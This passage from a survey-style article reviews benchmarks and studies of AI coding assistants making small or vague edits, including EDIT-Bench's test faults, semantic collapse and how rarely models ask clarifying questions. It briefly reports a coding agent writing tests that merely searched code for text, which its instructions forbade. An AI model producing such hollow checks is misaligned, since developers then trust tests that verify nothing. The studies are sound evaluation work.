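Gemini 3 Pro did best at repair, but 49% of its errors were faults it had left in place. For a weaker model, the figure was 74%. Among the commercial models, 8–12% of errors were new faults that the repair had introduced. These percentages are shares of all errors, not of all tasks, so they don't show how often models fail. Quality also varied between attempts at the same task. Counting only the worst of four attempts lowered Gemini's average score across all kinds of task from 67 to 54 out of 100. A user in an editor normally gets one attempt and does not know whether it was a good one.

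The benchmark also contained 600 edits, but most were far bigger than moving a notice. They added features such as shopping carts, and the models typically changed hundreds of lines. The main error in these edits was incomplete work. For Claude Opus 4.5, 40% of the errors were missing features and another 30% were half-finished ones. The repairs are a better guide to small requests because they typically changed 16 to 19 lines.

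*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, comes closer to requests like "centre this". It includes 359 edits from the histories of real projects, in which users had asked an AI tool to change a page, and 111 pages with display faults. The most common fault, at 42%, was poor alignment, where elements did not line up with each other or with the overall layout. When the nine models tested got edits wrong, they most often changed things nobody had mentioned, made only part of the change or made the wrong change. Their most common failure in repairs was to change nothing.

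The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The tasks also favoured them, because the researchers kept only edits with clear instructions, which would probably have excluded a bare "centre this".

### What a screenshot changes

In DesignBench, a screenshot made little difference, although it shows the effect of the rules on the page. DesignBench tested each model with the code alone, the screenshot alone or both, and a model scored the results from 0 to 10. For edits, Claude 3.7 scored 7.7 with the screenshot alone, 8.4 with the code alone and 8.4 with both. For repairs, the screenshot raised its score slightly, from 6.7 to 6.9, but lowered Gemini 2.0's from 6.7 to 6.3. When the models had to name the faults on a page, the best, GPT-4o, was right only 40% of the time.

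Newer models may read pictures better, but WebCompass found a similar pattern. Each model made much the same mixture of errors whether or not it received a screenshot with the code. The hardest to repair were semantic errors, such as a heading replaced with a plain `div`. A screenshot may not show this kind of error because the page can look the same, but a blind visitor's screen reader no longer announces the text as a heading.

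Guo and colleagues tested screenshots for a different job, finding faults in finished pages. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 408 pairs of page versions, 99 of which contained a real fault. In one condition, the models received a text description of each page as the browser had laid it out. In the other, they also received screenshots of the full page. The researchers' own program, XCompat, applied fixed rules to measurements from the browser, such as how far the content extends beyond the screen. Converted into counts, the results were:

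| Checker | Faults found (of 99) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| XCompat | 88 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 80 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, text and screenshots | 88 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, text only | 80 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, text and screenshots | 67 | 18 |

With screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight more faults but raised 30 more false alarms, while Opus 4.8 found fewer faults and raised more false alarms. Guo and colleagues suspect that full-page pictures contain many harmless differences that distract a model from clearer evidence in the text. But the text in this test was unusually informative because it came from the browser after layout. It included the kind of fact that the small models in the accessibility study lacked. The experiment shows that screenshots added little to good measurements, but they may still help a model that has only the source files.

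None of these studies tested close-ups of a single element, like those VS Code can attach to a request. One might at least show the model whether the box is already centred in some part of the page.

### Checking each edit in a browser

A more reliable approach is to apply the edit, measure the page and undo the edit if the measurements get worse. Wanscher and colleagues built such a loop after their disappointing trials. A program counts the faults on a page in a real browser, adds the new CSS and counts again, including in a window narrowed to 320 pixels. It keeps the CSS only if there are fewer faults and no new type has appeared. Otherwise, it restores the page and requests another attempt, up to three in all.

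They tried the loop on 42 test pages with 57 deliberate faults. The program found all 57 and raised no false alarm on the 12 clean pages. It also rejected all 126 edits from a script designed to do harm. When another script supplied correct fixes, the loop accepted them and repaired every faulty page. These tests show that the checking works, but they involved no language model, so it remains unknown how often one would find a fix that passes. The loop also protects only against the faults it counts, so an edit that removes one could still make the page uglier or harder to understand.

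A program can easily check the gold notice by measuring the gaps between it and the two sides of its container in the browser, and accepting the edit if both are 200 pixels. It can repeat the test in a narrow window to detect `width: 600px`, which would make the container wider than the screen. But the test's writer must first decide what the notice should be centred in. If `main` fills the left half of a 1,200-pixel window, a notice centred in `main` with 200 pixels on either side is 200 pixels from the left edge of the window and 800 from the right. The edit passes the test, but an organiser who meant the middle of the window will see at once that it is wrong.

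## Benchmarks built from developers' real requests

Whoever builds a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking the answers, has to decide what each request, such as "centre this", means. CanItEdit (2023) tests instructed edits with requests that its creators wrote. EDIT-Bench (2025) uses requests that developers typed at work, so its creators had to work out what each developer wanted. Both report pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's single answer passes all the tests.

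### One edit, two wordings

For CanItEdit, Cassano and colleagues had eight experienced Python programmers write 105 editing problems. Each problem has a piece of code, a hidden set of tests and two versions of the request. The "descriptive" version spells out the change and averages 82 tokens, while the "lazy" version imitates what people type to chatbots and averages 36.

One problem contains code for C4, a mathematical group of four rotations. The descriptive request lists the four angles in the old code and the eight the new code should have. The lazy request is "Edit the C4 class and its methods to represent the C8 group instead".

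Both versions use the same code and tests, so any difference in scores comes from the wording. GPT-4, the best model of the time, passed 63.3% of the problems with descriptive requests and 52.0% with lazy ones. Across all the models, the lazy wording lowered scores by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

These lazy requests are short, but they leave little doubt about what the user wants. The project's lead taught the writers to avoid ambiguity, and a model can work out the missing angles from the definition of C8. The 8.7-point gap is therefore mostly due to leaving out details that an expert could fill in. Requests that leave the user's intention open could produce a larger gap, because knowledge of Python isn't enough to determine, for example, whether the order of a waiting list matters.

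### From 2,672 accepted edits to 108 problems

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected real requests for *EDIT-Bench* through a free VS Code extension they built. It works like the instructed edits in Copilot and Cursor, except that the user receives answers from two models and can accept one. If the user's privacy settings allowed it, the extension saved the request, the file, the highlighted lines and the cursor position. People typically highlighted about 138 tokens in a file of about 4,500.

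The team then narrowed the collection down:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Edits that 458 users accepted | 2,672 |
| Only Python and JavaScript | Just over 1,700 |
| No near-duplicates, trivial requests or changes of style | About 470 |
| Only problems that the team could test | 108 |
| Translation into five languages | 540 |

Of the 108 original requests, 85 were in English, 15 in Russian and the rest in Spanish, Chinese or Polish. In the last step, GPT-4o translated each problem into the other four languages, which brought the total to 540 without adding any new programming tasks. The counts differ slightly between versions of the paper, and Chi and colleagues give 545 problems in the abstract published at ICLR.

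The developers' requests differ clearly from those that people write for a benchmark. Chi and colleagues set these side by side:

| Type of edit | Typed by a developer at work | Written for CanItEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature | "add example usage" | A request for a method with a given name, `header`, that produces a CSV file's header in list form |
| Changing a feature | "do not use R style, use python style" | A request to calculate covariance from three named inputs, in a stated order |
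| Fixing an error | A pasted error message that starts "RuntimeError: Cannot close a running event loop" | "Fix combination_unlimited_rep() so that it returns the right result", followed by the formula to use |

The shortest example is the single word "remove". The developer had highlighted nothing, so the extension could only add code, not delete a class or function. The file contained two faulty functions, `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, and Chi and colleagues concluded that the developer wanted working versions of them. A model given only the word "remove" could not infer this, and even with the whole file it is easy to miss.

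Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a second member of the team reviewed each set. They could not ask the developer, so they inferred the intent of each request from the code, the highlighted lines and the cursor position. They dropped a problem if it was still too ambiguous.

Chi and colleagues had first tried having a coding agent write the tests. The agent set up the software well, but its tests often just searched the code for particular text, which the instructions forbade. When the team ran models against tests made entirely by the agent, every model scored 0%. They suspect that the agent did not understand what the developers meant. Agents have improved since, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's own tests after a vague request.

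### Results from 2025

Each model received the request, the file and the highlighted lines, and had one attempt to rewrite the whole file with the change. It could not search the rest of the project or run the code. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first of 40 models, solving 64.8% of the 540 problems, and no other model reached 60%.

These scores are out of date. The newest models on Chi and colleagues' leaderboard, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, are from autumn 2025, and today's models are much stronger. The benchmark is still useful for what it shows about developers' requests.

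Even in 2025, the ranking was only a rough guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.8%, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5 at its default setting scored 49.3%, below the much older GPT-4o at 53.3%. Chi and colleagues found simple mistakes in GPT-5's wrong answers, such as bad indentation, which matters in Python. Chance also affects the scores. If the 108 original problems were a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The translated problems do little to reduce that margin, because a model that misunderstands a program in English will often misunderstand it in Spanish.

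On average, the models passed 52.2% of the bug fixes, 44.6% of the optimisations (changes that make code faster or more efficient) and 39.6% of the feature additions, which made up 43% of the problems. Cassano and colleagues had also found that bug fixes were the easiest type. A bug often comes with an error message or visibly wrong behaviour, which narrows the possible answers, while a new feature leaves more to decide.

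Chi and colleagues called a problem hard if at most 20 of the 40 models solved it. Requests in hard problems were just over a fifth as long as in the benchmark as a whole, while the highlighted code was slightly longer. This fits the idea that models fail when they have to infer what a request means from the code, but doesn't prove it, because Chi and colleagues, unlike Cassano's team, didn't compare longer and shorter versions of the same request. A few pasted error messages could also account for much of the difference, since they are very long and show exactly what went wrong.

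The team tested seven models with different amounts of context. Providing the highlighted lines along with the file and the request raised five models' scores by 0.4 to 3.5 points, but lowered o3-mini's by 3.7 points and Qwen3 Coder's by 2.6. Adding the cursor position as well raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 53.0% to 56.3%, but lowered GLM-4.6's from 56.5% to 44.8%.

Most of these changes are small. A drop of 3.7 points is 20 of the 540 problems, which could be four original problems failing in all five languages. GLM-4.6's drop is too large to explain this way. Extra context can evidently distract a model, even when it is accurate and a person would find it helpful.

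### Faults in the tests

In April 2026, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur published an audit of benchmarks for instructed code edits. They started with a catalogue of 180 coding benchmarks, added EDIT-Bench, and looked for those with edit requests written by people and answers checked by tests. After they excluded benchmarks for agents and those limited to bug fixing, only CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench remained.

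None of the 40 models had solved 15 of the 108 original problems in EDIT-Bench. One of the auditors read the answers of the 12 best models to each of these problems and traced 11 of the 15 failures to the benchmark:

- In one problem, the test software crashes before it checks anything.
- In another, it never copies a file that the program needs.
- A third requires the program to log errors, but the test looks for one exact piece of text in the code. It rejects an answer that follows recommended Python practice.
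- A Chinese request contains a word that can mean either "function", in the programming sense, or "functionality". All 12 models added the functionality to an existing loop, but the tests expect a separate function.

The Chinese request was still underspecified after two rounds of review, and the tests accept only one of its readings.

If no model can reasonably be expected to pass these 11 problems, the highest attainable score is 97 out of 108, or 89.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 72 of the 108 original problems (66.7%), which would be 72 out of 97 (74.2%) without the 11 faulty ones. The correction multiplies every model's score by 108/97, so the ranking stays the same. The 89.8% maximum is approximate, because a model could pass one or two of the 11 by luck, for example by writing the exact text that a test looks for.

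The other four unsolved problems were fair. In one, the developer wanted a program to keep doing other work during slow operations such as downloads. Ten of the 12 models added the right keywords but kept a command that stops all other work until the download finishes, a mistake that even someone who knows the keywords could miss.

Other faults make the scores too high. Half of the problems in EDIT-Bench have four or fewer tests, and 14 have only one. For the typical problem, the tests run 86% of the changed lines but only 40% of the lines in the file. In one problem, the tests read the text of the code and build their own table of data instead of running the developer's program, so the original broken version can still pass. Tests with such gaps also miss many unrequested changes. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite an earlier study in which adding tests to another benchmark lowered the scores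 of several leading models by 19–29%.

The corrected score of 74.2% could be too high or too low, because the auditors read the models' answers closely only for the problems that no model had solved. Tests for the other problems may still reject some correct answers or accept wrong ones. CanItEdit has stronger tests, with a median of 13 per problem, and they run nearly every line of code. Tests like these are much easier to write when the same person also writes the code and the request.

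### Why the score is not an everyday success rate

A score of 65% probably understates the share of developers' requests that succeeded in 2025. Chi and colleagues removed trivial requests, such as adding a single parameter (an input to a function), and requests about style, such as adding a comment. Models probably handle most of these well. To use invented numbers, if half of a developer's requests were trivial and succeeded 95% of the time, and the other half were like those in the benchmark and succeeded 65% of the time, the overall rate would be 80%. Nobody can calculate the real rate this way, because the team did not report how many of the requests it removed were trivial.

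Two other steps made the benchmark easier. It contains only requests for which the user accepted an answer, though users rejected both answers in 14.6% of the comparisons. The team also removed requests it could not understand. The benchmark therefore lacks the most ambiguous requests, which matter most for judging how far to trust an assistant.

The choice of programming languages also limits the result. Python accounts for over 90% of the problems in the two benchmarks together, and TypeScript, the most-used language on GitHub, is absent. Of the files Chi's team collected, 43% were in Python, 21% in JavaScript or TypeScript, 18% in PHP and 7% in HTML. The team dropped PHP and HTML at the first step, which ruled out requests such as centring a notice in an HTML file. It then tested about a quarter of the remaining Python candidates but only about a tenth of those in JavaScript, where the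 necessary software is harder to set up.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also compared the subjects of EDIT-Bench's problems with those in Copilot Arena, a log of autocomplete use. Websites and the server programs behind them made up 46% of the activity in the log but 24% of the problems. Artificial intelligence and machine learning made up 7% of the log and 36% of the problems. The comparison is imperfect because people may use autocomplete and instructed edits for different work.

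In EDIT-Bench, 31 of the 108 problems share their code with at least one other problem, and 11 of these come from one program that loads a collection of pictures. A model that misunderstands that program may fail several problems for the same reason, so the true margin of error is larger than 9 points.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code that passes good tests may still not be good enough to keep. Contributors to open-source projects propose changes as pull requests, and a maintainer decides whether to merge each one into the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined agents' answers to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to such projects. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the answers that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for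 inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

At that rate, if an agent scored 60%, maintainers would merge about 30% of its answers without changes. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the agents could do, because they did not get the comments and chance to revise that a human contributor normally would.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, scores code partly on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the current version largely keeps. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the marking criteria, separating blockers, which would stop a merge, from less serious points such as readability. An answer that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other answer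 receives a weighted share of the points.

Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the agent changed only what it needed to, or that the tests it wrote fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked. A language model judges qualities such as style. Another tool adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which should prevent some of the unfair rejections found in EDIT-Bench.

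In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this (simplified):

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The maintainer wanted both lines to go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
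```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so users cannot tell them apart. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, the first version will save only the first line. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have let it pass, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more emphasis on things the request does not mention, such as following a project's conventions and reusing existing code. In the waiting-list project, a maintainer might reject a new line that removes duplicates, even if it is correct, because `unique_members` already does this.

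The new version also tests thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent should find and fix both. This can conflict with the rule against unnecessary changes. For example, if the organiser reports duplicates in the list for one course, it may be unclear whether the assistant should also correct the lists for the others. A maintainer can decide this in advance for a benchmark, but in an editor the assistant has to guess or ask.

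Claude Opus 5.5 came first in October with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 18% and 46% on this version, compared with between 44% and 55% on the previous one. These figures are average scores, not pass rates. A failed answer scores zero and a passing one at most 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

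The scores are weak evidence of how well models make small edits, because the tasks often involve changes to many files. The agent also works autonomously, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes of the previous version, whereas a user in an editor can correct it along the way. In June, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks. Withholding them keeps them out of models' training data but prevents outsiders from auditing them as Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited EDIT-Bench.

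Human maintainers also miss problems in code. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle cases the original did not handle. In one project, an agent helping with the review found a security hole in code the maintainers had already accepted.

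## Experiments with vague requests

CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench avoided or dropped requests whose meaning could not be determined. Other researchers deliberately make requests unclear. They take programming tasks with a known right answer, remove part of the description or make it vague, and observe whether a model asks for clarification or guesses.

### One request, several programs

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write the feasible interpretations of a description d as a set of programs:

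I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}

The set holds every program that satisfies the description, and P* is the one the user wants.

For "remove the duplicates", the set contains one program that sorts the names and another that keeps them in sign-up order. A third program would drop everyone who appears more than once. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates this reading with a list of numbers, [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Dropping people who signed up twice would make no sense for a waiting list, but the same program would suit someone looking for ticket numbers that occur only once.

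A model picks its tokens partly by chance, so one might expect its answers to a vague request to vary. Several methods for detecting unclear requests rely on this. They have the model write multiple programs, run them on the same inputs, and treat different outputs as a sign that the request can be read in more than one way.

Richter and Papadakis found that models often interpret a vague request the same way every time, which their paper calls semantic collapse. Collapse is benign if the repeated program is P* and harmful (the paper's "detrimental") if it is any other. The user can't tell the two apart by comparing answers, because the answers agree in both cases.

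### Ten answers that agree

Their study, from July 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks of Python tasks. MBPP has 378 short problems for beginners, HumanEval has 164 small functions to write, and the part of LiveCodeBench they used has 182 competition problems. The models also received versions of these tasks that other researchers had made unclear on purpose. MBPP has three such versions:

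- Ambiguous, with wording that allows several readings.
- Incomplete, with one or more requirements left out.
- Contradictory, with requirements that conflict, so that a program can follow only some of them.

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench have one unclear version each. In every case, P* is whatever the tests of the original benchmark expect.

For each description, a model wrote up to ten programs. Richter and Papadakis ran them on the benchmark's test inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs, however different their code. They stopped as soon as a second group appeared, because that ruled out collapse. They counted the task as a harmful collapse if all ten programs fell into one group and failed the tests.

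The grouping can separate two programs only if their outputs differ on the chosen inputs. The sign-ups Ann, Bob, Ann would not separate the sorting program from the order-keeping one, but Zoe, Ann, Zoe would.

One of the original MBPP tasks is to find the largest value in a list that mixes different kinds of data. The description does not define "largest" for such a list. Here are three readings, applied to an invented list:

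```python
values = ["tea", 3, 7.5, 4]

max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, int))           # 4
max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, (int, float)))  # 7.5
max(values, key=str)                                   # "tea"
```

The largest whole number is 4, the largest number of any kind is 7.5, and "tea" comes last if Python compares everything as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently looked for the largest number of any kind. Many programmers would probably have done the same, and the choice was wrong only because the tests check for the largest whole number.

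How many matching answers would it take to be fairly sure that a model has only one reading to offer? Suppose it gives some other behaviour with probability ε on each attempt. The chance that k attempts in a row all miss that behaviour is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the number of attempts has to be at least

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean "rounded up". For ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.90 is 28.4, so k = 29. After 29 matching answers, one can say with 95% confidence that the next answer has at most a 10% chance of behaving differently. The ten answers in the study give a much weaker bound of about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. A bound of 1% takes about 300 answers per task. For the 378 MBPP tasks, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one answer each.

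Even 300 matching answers would show only that the model rarely offers another reading. The formula contains nothing about what the user wants.

These are the shares of tasks with harmful collapse for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Benchmark | Original descriptions | Unclear versions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 11% | Ambiguous 23%, incomplete 32%, contradictory 50% |
| HumanEval | 3% | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32% | 32% |

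Across the three models, the highest rate on any unclear version was 55%. Generating more answers and increasing randomness helped only a little. With 25 answers per task instead of ten, GPT-4.1-mini still collapsed harmfully on 8.5% of the original MBPP tasks. When Richter and Papadakis raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.2 to 1.0, the rate fell from 15% to 10%.

Not all of these failures come from misreading the description. Competition problems are hard, and a model may make the same mistake ten times on a clear description. The count does not distinguish such mistakes from wrong interpretations. In the contradictory tasks, no program can satisfy the whole description and the tests accept only one resolution, so the high failure rate is partly a result of the task design. The ambiguous and incomplete versions of MBPP are the best guide to vague requests.

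The LiveCodeBench figure did not rise, probably because the benchmark's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which partly make up for unclear wording. Someone who types three words into an editor supplies no such examples.

Unclear descriptions made the models' answers more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency rose by a factor of 2.8. Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning, but a user who asks again and gets the same behaviour has learned little about whether the model read the request as they meant it. An agent that checks its work by solving the task a second time has the same problem.

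### Whether assistants ask

An assistant could ask instead of guessing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models do so. The benchmark removes one to three necessary details from each of 419 competition problems and instructs models either to write the code or to ask one question at a time. In one problem, the task is to compute "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For A = 2 and B = 3, the first gives 25 and the second gives 7.

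The tasks lacked 1.65 details on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about 0.3 questions per task and GPT-5 about 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of its questions were not about the missing details. Letting Claude reason before it answered did not help, and it asked slightly fewer questions. When two or three details were missing, models sometimes asked about one of them but rarely about all of them.

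The models without extended reasoning were fairly good at detecting a missing unit or number of decimal places, but poor at detecting a missing rule for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. Even the best of these models produced questions about only one in eight such rules. The order of the waiting list is one of these harder-to-detect omissions, because the request reads perfectly well without it.

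Two PhD students decided which details counted as missing. A model that asked about anything else was told the point was not ambiguous, so some reasonable questions may have been counted as unnecessary.

Newer models still ask too rarely. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used the same tasks and found that GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the needed questions. Of the questions it did ask, 59% were about a missing detail, so it was not asking at random. The study also tested two complete coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, both running the small open model Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked 6% of the needed questions and OpenHands asked 8%. On the 80 tasks with no missing details, OpenHands still asked something in about a third of cases, and Claude Code did so in 5%. Both agents might do much better with a stronger model.

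Agents sometimes stop to ask in everyday use. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes a case of an agent pausing to offer the user a choice of workflows. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The count of pauses does not show how many necessary questions the agent failed to ask. Most instructed edits are also simple tasks, which give an agent less reason to pause.

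The problem also occurs outside code. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on incomplete problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine. The models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking questions too early.

### What questions achieve and cost

Richter and Papadakis also used an existing method, ClarifyGPT, to simulate a conversation. GPT-4.1-mini writes several programs, and if they behave differently, it writes a question about the difference. Another model, which has access to the intended program, supplies the user's answer. The cycle repeats until all the programs behave the same way.

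*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works on a much larger scale, with 100 tasks built from software jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance platform Upwork. An agent first questions a simulated client, with no time limit, and then builds the software without further help. The table gives the share of tasks solved in each experiment.

| Tasks | Model | Vague description | With questions | Full description |
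|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 51% | 76% |
| MBPP, contradictory | GPT-4.1-mini | 11% | 14% | 76% |
| HumanEval, unclear | GPT-4.1-mini | 71% | 83% | 84% |
| Upwork projects | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Upwork projects | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In the simulated conversations, collapse limited how much questions could help. On 23% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, all of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed on a wrong behaviour at the start, so the method never asked a question. By the end, the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in every task the method had failed to solve. The method could also ask about the wrong thing. If two programs misread the request in the same basic way and differ only in how they treat an empty list, it asks about empty lists.

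The gains on the Upwork projects are striking, but they are weak evidence about small edits, because the tests had to start the software and feed it data in a particular way, and only the client could supply some of those details. An agent that asked no questions could therefore fail even if its program was sensible. The agents also had explicit instructions to clarify such details. Given the same opportunity to ask, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models, at 67%.

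Some of the benefit may come from writing the requirements down. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, built games and web applications from three benchmarks. It did better working from a requirements document than from the original request, even when the document was written without any answers from a user. A document based on a conversation with the user improved the results further.

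Questions take up the user's time, and asking more of them doesn't necessarily help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of real software bugs, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions before the agent started work. The training rewarded questions about information that mattered to the outcome and that a typical user could supply. With answers from a simulated user, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks. It did about as well with questions from GPT-5, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per task, compared with the small model's 3.0. Additional questions often brought no improvement or even lowered success, because the answers added irrelevant material to the context.

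The wording of a question also determines who can answer it. A user can say which web address appears in an error message, but hardly anyone can describe "the internal state of the cache manager", an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues. The organiser of the evening course could easily say whether people should stay in sign-up order. Asking whether the function should return a list or a set would only replace the model's guess with the organiser's.

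In *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), one small model decides whether a request is clear enough, and another, trained on about 10,000 examples, asks questions if it is not. Given an unfinished function for fetching user data, for example, the system asks which data the function should return and what should happen if the fetch fails. Raters preferred its final answers to those of the same base model without questions in about 80% of cases. This is weak evidence for current assistants because the base model had only 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini generated the training data, and the ratings measured preference rather than whether the code worked.

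The CONTRA experiment is the most discouraging, because it improved the questions a great deal but the code very little. Its method starts by listing possible questions, rather than waiting for the model's programs to disagree, and writes two plausible answers to each. It then generates three programs for each answer, runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two sets give reliably different results. For the waiting list, it might consider "Should the names stay in sign-up order?" and write programs for both yes and no. The two sets would give different results on the input Zoe, Ann, Zoe, even if the model would never have written the order-keeping version on its own.

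With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, up from 15%, though about half of its questions were still unnecessary. But the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models were apparently guessing many of the missing details correctly without asking. They may also have seen some of the original problems in training, which would make them guess better here than on private code.

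### Confirming an example

A user who can't describe a requirement may still recognise a wrong result. TiCoder, a system from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, uses this by showing the user examples of what the code would do. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. From the user's request, a model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output.
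2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, and the user answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the input makes no sense.
4. The system discards the programs that conflict with the answer and may show another test.
5. It returns the remaining programs together with the tests the user approved.

To choose the test, the system counts how many programs pass and how many fail each one, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If two of five programs pass a test and three fail, the test scores 2/3. If all five pass, it scores zero, because no answer could narrow the choice of program.

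Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, gives the request "Find the shared elements from two lists" as an example. The system asks the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. When the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the system with 15 people who knew Python. Nine came from universities, although Lahiri calls the whole group professional developers. Each person did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions, or judge whether the list contained one. With two of the three versions, they saw two tests before they saw the programs.

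| Version | Correct judgements | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User says whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User types the expected output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The difference between 40% and 84% is statistically significant, and so is the reduction in mental load for both versions with tests. The differences in time are not statistically significant, so checking the tests did not measurably slow people down.

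Typing the output led to more mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer in the pass-or-fail version accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it typed 3. This mistake is serious because the system then discards every correct program. Some people might also have accepted 3 if the pass-or-fail version had displayed it.

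In a simulation with a user who always answered correctly, GPT-4's first choice passed the tests on 67% of MBPP tasks without TiCoder, 82% after one answer and 84% after five. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that the first example matched the intended behaviour on 61% of MBPP tasks and 73% of HumanEval tasks, and that a user had to look at fewer than two examples on average to find a match. In the simulation, however, the model had to write 100 programs and 50 tests for every task, which would be a lot of computation for a three-word request.

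Harmful collapse also weakens this method. If every candidate sorts the waiting list, they all give the same output on every test, so every test scores zero and the system has no basis for choosing which one to show. The organiser could still catch the mistake, but only if the test shown happened to be one where sorting changes the order. The user study did not cover this situation, because the researchers had put a correct program into every set of five.

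*HiLDe* (2025) describes an assistant that marks where the model made an important choice in the code and explains the alternatives. In a study, 18 programmers produced significantly safer code with it than with an ordinary assistant. But they had to understand the code to choose between the alternatives, whereas judging an example of a waiting list only requires knowing what one should look like.

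### When guessing is better

Suppose a guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong guess costs c to put right, and a question costs q and always settles the matter. Asking is then worthwhile only if

p × c > q

If a question takes 20 seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes a minute to notice and correct, asking saves time only if the guess would be wrong more than a third of the time. Guessing is therefore usually best for "centre this", because the user sees the result at once and can ask for a change. If a mistake would go unnoticed for weeks and then take an hour to repair, asking saves time if the guess would be wrong more than once in 180 times.

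These figures are invented, but there is evidence that guesses are often right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 88% of the unclear HumanEval tasks at the first attempt, compared with 93% of the originals. The developers who wrote EDIT-Bench's requests also accepted one of the two answers in most comparisons, although they may have accepted some wrong ones. But Claude solved only 39% of the incomplete MBPP tasks, down from 80%. A model would need to distinguish these kinds of request, and collapse makes this hard to do from its own answers.

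An assistant can also guess first and report the guess afterwards. Fang and colleagues turned CONTRA into an add-on for Claude Code that works this way. In one demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent wrote code that could also enable other formats. The add-on listed this choice among five decisions for the user to review, along with a test showing how the alternative would behave.

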